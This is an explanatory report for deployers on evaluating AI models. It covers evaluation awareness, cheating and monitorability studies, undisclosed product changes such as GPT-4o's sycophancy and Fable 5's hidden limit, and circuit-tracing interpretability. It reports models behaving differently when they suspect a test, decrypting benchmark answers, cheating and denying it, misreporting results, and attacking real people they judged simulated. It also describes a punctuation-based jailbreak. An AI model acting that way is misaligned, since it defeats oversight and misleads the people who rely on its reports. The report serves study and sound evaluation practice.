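The Mythos Preview card from April 2026 has 32 pages of white-box analysis, including a section on awareness that the model does not state and another on inhibiting the corresponding patterns. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, there were internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test. It also shows that the model's written comments are an unreliable guide to this awareness. Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more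 often than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

The awareness figures for April (29%) and November (43%) are not directly comparable. The April figure is the share of transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and the November figure is the share in which this also shaped a choice. Because the November condition is stricter, the real rise may be larger than 14 points, but it may also be smaller, since the methods differ.

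The September card for version 5.1 has only about four pages of white-box analysis. Anthropic seems to have turned a series of separate investigations into a routine score for every transcript. The score makes successive models easier to compare, but it cannot replace the experiments in which researchers suppressed the awareness and watched what happened.

### Why awareness weakens a test

The more often a model suspects a test, the less a low failure rate can prove. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees 10 failures, a rate of 1%. If the model suspected a test in 430 of the runs, the other 570 contain at most 10 failures, so the failure rate without suspicion is no higher than 1.8%. If it suspected a test in 960 runs, all 10 failures could be among the remaining 40, a rate of 25%. In general, when a share *a* of the runs involves suspicion and the overall failure rate is *x*, the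 rate without suspicion can be as high as

*x* / (1 − *a*).

This is a worst case, not an estimate. The failures may be spread evenly, or suspicion may cause them. But the accountancy firm from the first section, which pays for a $2 check whenever the error rate exceeds 2%, could skip the check in the first case and could not safely skip it in the second. As *a* approaches 1, a good test result gives less information about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

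A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its ability scores. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. A firm that wanted a research assistant would learn little from questions the model answered this way.

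Awareness is one of several difficulties for people who oversee AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, summarised its recent findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examine the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

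### The missing estimate

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, either in direction or in size. Without one, a reader does not know whether to adjust the card's failure rates upwards or downwards. Evidence from elsewhere points both ways.

Two days after the release, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported an experiment with a honeypot, a test containing a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If ordinary work resembles the runs without the sentence, a test that the model recognised would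 have shown about a fifth of the true rate. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment over a couple of days.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published on OpenAI's research blog, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring substantially improved the results when the stated objective was correct and substantially worsened them when it was wrong.

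The two results can be reconciled if the agent's behaviour depends on its guess about the purpose of the test. peralice's sentence announced a benchmark, but it also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to stating the objective. An agent that meets a locked folder might think it is being tested for persistence and try to break in, or think it is being tested for obedience and stop. The same model could therefore look too good in one evaluation and too bad in another, and a single correction factor for the whole card would be wrong for most of its results.

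A model that wrongly believes a situation is a test can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a deployer can't rely on a model to tell a simulation from reality.

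Anthropic does not appear to have replied to cheema publicly, but it has acknowledged the general problem several times. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. cheema also credits the company with acknowledging that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published the day after cheema's post, states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

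These acknowledgements justify some caution but do not give deployers a number. Anthropic could provide a partial estimate from data it already has by reporting failure rates separately for transcripts that score below 6 and for the rest. The comparison would be imperfect because an extreme scenario may both look like a test and provoke bad behaviour. Rerunning the same scenarios with the model's test awareness suppressed would be a better method, and Anthropic's earlier cards show that its researchers know how to do this. OpenAI has taken a more direct approach. Hsu and Arnesen write that they have begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. That gap is more useful to most deployers than the 43% figure because it concerns what the agent does and can be measured without interpreting activations.

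### Failure rates from outside

Anthropic's tests mostly compare Claude models with one another, but buyers also want to know how they compare with other companies' models. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic generally takes its figures for those models from the companies' published results or from public leaderboards. An outside tester can give models from several companies the same kind of task, as AISI has done with OpenAI and Anthropic models to see how often they cheat.

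AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule in order to reach the goal. In tests of hacking skills, where the model must find a hidden string of characters, common forms were searching the internet for the solution and attacking systems that were not part of the task. An AI monitor read the records of each run and may have missed cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated in some runs, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The comparison was made too early to include Mythos 5.2, and an agent doing a firm's own work may have quite different shortcuts available.

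AISI also found that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, so a firm cannot assume that an upgrade will help. When asked whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A firm that wants to know whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run therefore has to check the record of its actions.

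In outside tests, as in Anthropic's own, a low rate of cheating may partly reflect the model recognising honeypots and behaving better in them. peralice suspected something similar after finding almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments of a benchmark still in development. The model did exploit flaws in a public benchmark task that was not a honeypot. In one honeypot where it cheated, it also claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and a quick reading of the runs did not reveal the discrepancy.

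A deployer has an advantage over all these testers because it can hide its tests among real work. The accountancy firm could take the 149 test cases that its 2% threshold requires from filings its staff have already checked, and mix them unmarked into the ordinary queue with the usual instructions.

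## When the product in use differs from the documented model

When a firm tests an AI product on its own cases, the results apply only to the product as it was that day. Besides the model, a product usually has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It may also have web search, filters, and a rule for what happens when a filter blocks a request. Together these make up the product's configuration, and the developer can change most of it without changing the model's name.

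For example, the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app. A counselling charity whose own software sends requests to the model through the developer interface (API) would write its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get the fix.

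### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The name GPT-4o also stayed the same, so a firm that had tested the model in March had no sign that its results might be out of date. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later.

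OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

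The new version did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had helped to cause the problem. None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it.

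Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. This partly meets the request of a user in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, who wanted to understand the model's day-to-day changes. But a list of known limitations would not have helped in April, because OpenAI did not yet know about the sycophancy.

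### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

The first version of the Fable 5 card, dated 9 June 2026, described several filters, including one for requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. The card said "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", in a passage the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the next day. Anthropic would keep these requests on Fable rather than switch them to another model, but would make Fable less effective at them, for instance by modifying the prompt or using steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction.

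Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been very noticeable. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount, the limit would have applied to 30% of their traffic.

The limit was meant to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. It explained its reasons for hiding the limit only when it reversed the decision, in a statement that Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. People can probe a visible filter to learn what triggers it, so making one robust takes longer, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. A hidden filter can also be narrower and block fewer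 harmless requests.

After strong criticism, Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. Flagged requests would fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see each time this happened. Anthropic apologised and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that the visible filter would wrongly flag more requests until it improved.

The card's changelog records that Anthropic updated the limit and its description, but not that the original limit was invisible. It also does not give the exact time the change took effect for customers, and the announcement gave the timing only as "starting this week". An engineer who got a strangely poor answer on 10 or 11 June could not have used the changelog to find out why.

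Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work, and points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users cannot see. But he argues that a hidden limit raises suspicion among many more people than it affects. In his view, openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the limit plausibly broke a commitment in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. Forethought is more worried about what other companies could do with the same technique, such as giving worse answers to one political party's supporters without disclosing it. It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions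 of this kind and publish a "system spec" covering the whole product as well as the model.

For a deployer, a visible fallback is clearly better, even if it happens more often. Suppose that Fable is right on 99% of an accountancy firm's outputs and Opus on 90%, and that 5% of requests fall back to Opus. The 5% is roughly the rate Mowshowitz gives for all of Fable's filters together, but the accuracy figures are invented. As before, a check costs $2 and an error $100. Average accuracy is 98.55%, which is above the firm's 98% threshold, so a firm that could not see the fallbacks would check nothing. Over 10,000 outputs, it would lose $14,500 to 145 errors. If it could see them, it would spend $1,000 checking only the 500 outputs from Opus and lose $9,500 to the remaining 95 errors, saving $4,000 overall.

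What customers see when a fallback occurs depends on how they use Claude. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) explains that its apps switch to Opus automatically and notify the user. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Customers can write their own fallback or turn on Anthropic's, which then appears in the response. Those who do neither get no answer, so their software needs to handle blocked requests.

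### The election-answer test

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to each product in the same words, covering every candidate in 63 close races (Gardner 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

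In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten.

McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. An Anthropic spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had done part of their research through an API. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

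In 2024, PBS reported that Meta had made this kind of objection, complaining that a similar test did not reflect what users would see. Some evidence suggests that the interface can affect the answers. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the web versions of Claude and ChatGPT sometimes gave more accurate answers than their API versions had given months earlier. But that test asked each chatbot only six questions, and the models may have changed in those months.

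Anthropic was also changing Claude during the month of the test. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on 15 October that Claude would direct voters to data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. Some of the October answers may therefore have come from a version without this data.

The testers' comparison is a relevant reply, but they gave no figures for it. If they had compared 100 answers from each interface and found error rates of 33% and 25%, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 13 percentage points. They could easily have missed an eight-point improvement and called the interfaces comparable.

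Who is right matters a lot to claude.ai users. For a company that builds a voter information service on the API, the API results are the relevant ones, and Anthropic's objection implies that the company may have to supply some safeguards itself. The company should also test its service well before the election, because the same error rate would mislead far more people when election questions surge. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at about 0.5% of US conversations on claude.ai in a sample week, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share above 5% on Election Day.

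### A minimum change record

In all three cases, a deployer would have needed much the same information, which the table presents as a record with six entries. A dash means that nobody reported a change.

| Entry | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude Fable 5 | Claude in the election test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | New version under the same name | – | Testers' summary gives only the product name |
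| System prompt | Changed as a stopgap | – | Recently updated on claude.ai |
| Safeguards | – | Visible filter replaces hidden limit | Some possibly inactive through the API |
| Fallback rules | – | Opus 4.8 in the apps; optional through the API | – |
| Date | 24–25 April 2025; reversed from 28 April | Card of 9 June 2026, revised 11 June | October 2026 |
| Retests needed | Does the model agree with false statements? | Work on AI development; share of requests blocked | Deadlines and polling places, through the interface in use |

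The last entry depends on what the deployer does. An accountancy firm could ignore the filter on AI development. A voter service with Spanish-speaking users should test in both English and Spanish. In Gardner's results, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Neither side can fill in the record alone, because a firm that uses the API knows its own system prompt but only the developer knows when it has changed a filter. The AI Act's item on planned changes would not cover an unplanned reversal like Anthropic's. Developers may object that details of their filters help people evade them, and Anthropic's experience gives this some weight. But the record needs only the date of the change, the filter's subject and the effect on customers, not the exact words that trigger the filter.

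### Fixed versions and notices

Developers already provide parts of this record. OpenAI and Anthropic let API customers choose a fixed version of many models, so that an update does not replace it without warning. This would protect a firm from a change like the one to GPT-4o, but it would not have protected anyone from the hidden limit on Fable 5, because Anthropic can change its filters without changing the version name.

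A fixed version can also become unavailable. The software vendor bike4mind reports on its *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* page that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, following a US export-control directive. A firm that depends on one model therefore needs to test a replacement in advance.

Developers give notice of changes in several ways. OpenAI has promised to explain its updates to ChatGPT, and Anthropic publishes changelogs for its cards. The most useful notice is probably the one Anthropic attaches to individual API responses, because a firm's software can record it automatically and send the affected outputs to a person.

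### What interpretability could add

Interpretability research cannot replace a record of the developer's changes. Filters and fallback rules are mostly outside the main model, so its activations don't show them. A steering vector does alter the activations, and someone with full access could detect it by comparing them with the unmodified model's, but anyone with that much access could also read that record.

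Customers can compare only outputs, which makes a rare intervention hard to find. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of a firm's requests, the firm would have to send about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance that at least one was affected. It would then have to recognise that the answer was worse than usual.

Model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions, could be more useful for deciding what to retest. The Fable 5 card's chapter on white-box analysis includes a related comparison between stages of training. Anthropic found that grader awareness, the model's recognition that its output will be graded, increased during training. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. A developer that saw a similar increase between two releases would have good reason to retest how the new model reports on its work.

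The same approach might have helped with GPT-4o. If it had shown that a pattern linked to agreeing with users was stronger in the April version, OpenAI would have had firmer evidence than its testers' impressions. But once somebody suspects sycophancy, it is easier to give the model false statements and count how often it agrees. Comparing internals would help more if it could reveal changes nobody had thought to test for. If it produced a long list of differences, the developer would still have to work out which ones affect behaviour. If it found no difference, the developer would still need to run the usual tests, because the method might have missed something or the system prompt or filters might have changed.

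The accountancy firm doesn't need any of this if it keeps its 149 test cases. It should rerun them all after every announced change, and a random 50 each week in case of an unannounced one. If the error rate had risen to 5%, those 50 would contain at least one error about 92% of the time. A single error could be chance, but it would be a good reason to run the other 99.

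## Tracing how a language model adds numbers and invents facts

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that explain in unusual detail how a commercial language model arrived at particular answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Current models are far more capable, and researchers have since developed other tools, but the study is still a good example of a mechanistic explanation. Two of its findings concern how the model adds numbers and invents facts, which matter to many deployers.

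### From a prompt to a graph

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each word. The individual units of an MLP are hard to interpret, and circuit tracing works around this problem in four steps.

First, the researchers train a more readable replacement for the MLP layers. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features. Training rewards the replacement for reproducing the MLPs' outputs and penalises it for using many features at once, so about 235 were active at each token on average. A researcher labels a feature by reading passages in which it is active.

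The researchers then run a prompt and record which features are active. They add an error term wherever the replacement differs from Haiku and take the attention patterns from Haiku, so the replacement gives exactly the same output on that prompt.

The third step is to calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

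A feature's activity is the sum of the influences it receives, if that sum exceeds a threshold. These influences form an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

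The graph describes the replacement model, so it only provides hypotheses about Haiku. In the last step, the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This suggests that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step and had not only memorised the answer to the whole question.

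### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. In the attribution graph, some paths estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

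The researchers could describe these features precisely because they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The digit-pair features work like a memorised addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary because a feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every sum equal to 5, using an input *f*(*a*) from the first number and *g*(*b*) from the second. For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the inputs come to

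*f*(1) + *g*(4) + *f*(2) + *g*(3),

which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both of the first two sums, it must therefore be active for at least one of the other two, and neither of those equals 5.

The interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which kept the estimated size of the sum but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence about exactly how they combine.

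Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of this method. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe addition from explanations people have written, and separately learns to add through whatever computation gives the right answers in training.

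A model's description of how it reached a total may be a plausible account of how a person would have done the sum, so it is not evidence that the total is right. An accountancy firm would do better to repeat the sum in a spreadsheet.

The graph also suggests that when the model gets a sum wrong, the last digit may still be correct. If the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, the answer should be right as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 88 for 36 + 59 would give 85, which is wrong by exactly ten, and a reviewer who checked only the last digits would miss the error. This prediction extrapolates from a simplified graph of one model, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test it. The firm could test it on its own model by running a few thousand sums with known answers and counting the errors. This would also give the firm the error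 rate, which it could not get from the graph.

The tests should probably include more than plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same digit-pair feature active in a table where the cost rose by $8,970 in each row, and in academic citations where the publication year can be calculated from the volume number. In one citation, they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, and the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A fault in such a feature could therefore also affect dates and tables.

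### Familiar names and invented papers

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an invented name, and Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball".

The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer unless something indicates that it has the information. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress this group, so the model answers. The name Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines.

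When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to change the features much more strongly than they normally vary. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

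This mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and strongly suppressing them made Haiku decline that question too. Haiku apparently recognised the name and then guessed a plausible title.

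For a library that lets students ask a model for papers by a given author, the Karpathy case suggests testing well-known authors as well as obscure ones, particularly on their less famous work. A librarian might otherwise test mainly obscure authors, reasonably assuming that the model knows least about them.

Suppose that the library, like the accountancy firm, can skip checks when the error rate is below 2%. It asks 149 questions about well-known authors and 149 about obscure ones. If the model invents papers in 15 answers about well-known authors and none about obscure ones, the library should check only the answers about well-known authors. The library divides the questions this way because of the mechanism, but the two error rates come entirely from the test. Another model might show the opposite pattern, and Lindsey and colleagues traced only one naturally occurring error of this kind.

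### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. The error can be much larger on unusual text. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace why Haiku refused.

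The graphs also take the attention patterns as given and don't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about what year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph showed that features associated with option B led to the answer, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. A school could not tell from this graph whether the model had recalled the date or guessed it.

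Another difficulty is that the graphs normally show only active features. For the question about Karpathy, the important fact was that the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. The researchers knew to look for these features because they had compared a familiar name with an unfamiliar one. Someone investigating an unknown fault would not know which prompts to compare.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues first used only text examples to label a feature for adding 6 and 9, and thought it was for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test every two-digit sum. Researchers can't check a feature for medical advice this way, because nobody can list every possible request for it.

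Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on medical questions. They described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease. In another case, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one heart condition against another.

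Attribution graphs would be much less useful to a hospital than the pneumonia model's readable curves, which applied to all patients. Each graph covers one prompt about one patient, and even if that graph looks sensible, the next patient's may look quite different.

The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, not counting experiments to confirm it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, puts the effort at a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. If the accountancy firm's 149 test cases were that short, studying their graphs would take about 150 to 300 hours and, at the researchers' success rate, explain about 37 of the cases.

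More recent evidence suggests that partial explanations are the norm. Barez and colleagues' survey describes two tests for a circuit, the set of connected components thought to produce a behaviour. Researchers can remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, or disable everything else to see whether it remains. Few small circuits pass both tests, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The components outside it may handle unusual cases. This is a serious gap for deployers because ordinary testing is weakest on those cases.

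### Automatic labels and readouts in words

By 2026, researchers had made the graphs much cheaper to interpret. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

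The automatic labels are less detailed than the best human ones. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure, so the method would probably have missed the separate paths a model uses to add 36 and 59. They also used the method to label the graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had another model select ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, apparently because the model was about to name a river. Neither graph revealed a fault, but searching this many graphs by hand would have been impractical.

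A good label can still describe something the model does not use. Patel and colleagues tested whether another language model could match the descriptions of their feature groups to the features in each group, and the automatic groups scored at least as well as human ones. This shows that the descriptions fit the features, but the researchers had to suppress and boost the features to show that the model uses them, as they did for the questions about capitals. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

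Another approach traces circuits through the model's own neurons instead of through a replacement model. *ADAG* (2026), which also describes graphs automatically, cites evidence that these circuits can be about as compact as those made of trained features. Using neurons would remove the worry that a replacement computes its answers differently from the original. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons considerably harder to interpret than the features they trained.

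Some newer tools describe activations in words instead of using a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one that uses three copies of a language model. Researchers take an activation from the first copy, the second turns it into a written explanation, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

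The explanations are much easier to read than a graph, but they can be false. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example in which the explanation cited a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. A high training score does not show that every statement in an explanation is true, because the score measures how well the explanation helps to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on a whole conversation is impractical.

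On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, the explanations indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated. They indicated this in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The difference is relevant to anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark scores, but the figures do not show whether the awareness raises or lowers Claude's score.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how changes in the activations affect the words the model is likely to produce later, averaged over 1,000 texts. They can then turn any activation into a ranked list of words. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug, the list showed that the model had detected it.

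The Jacobian lens works only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens shows which concepts are present but reveals little about how the model computes them. It may also not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with an older method, the logit lens, on two small models from 2019. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. Results on such old models do not refute the findings on Claude, but they are a reason to test the lens on each new model.

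Reading a model's activations may be no better than asking it questions for finding invented facts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one informal test, a model gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, including two of the false ones. Asking the original model follow-up questions about its statements worked about as well, though this was a single example. A deployer can ask such questions through any chat window, whereas using an oracle requires access to the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also reports that about half of such oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

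### Failures predicted from a mechanism

A deployer would benefit most if knowledge of a mechanism revealed a failure before users or testers ran into it. Lindsey and colleagues provide a small example. They studied a prompt that hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words and asked for instructions. Haiku began to comply and refused only after finishing a sentence. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence contributed to the refusal. The researchers reasoned that Haiku would refuse later if it used no punctuation. They added a request for unpunctuated text to the prompt, and the trick worked somewhat better.

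Here the researchers used a mechanism to predict a failure, which a behavioural test confirmed. But they were building on a weakness they already knew about, and further experiments suggested that much of the effect passed through attention, which the graph leaves out. A tester who tried enough variations of the prompt might have found the same failure without a graph.

In a second example, closer to office work, the researchers asked Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and told it that the user had worked out a particular answer by hand. Haiku wrote out a calculation that arrived at the user's answer. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards from that answer, choosing an intermediate result that would fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's calculation consistently ended at the new one. With an easier problem, the square root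 of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and wrong suggestions did not change the result.

An accountancy firm that wants a model to check a total should therefore leave the expected total out of the prompt. Again, researchers did not need to know the mechanism to discover the problem. Earlier studies had changed parts of prompts and found that models' written reasoning failed to mention what had influenced their answers. The graph explained how this happened in one case. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to detect such mismatches by tracing selected words of a model's written reasoning and comparing them with the internal computation.

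Interpretability sometimes helps explain a failure after it has appeared. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages. Written readouts of its activations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. That helps a developer, who can remove the data. A deployer would have noticed the problem from the answers and would mainly want to know how often it happened and when it was fixed.

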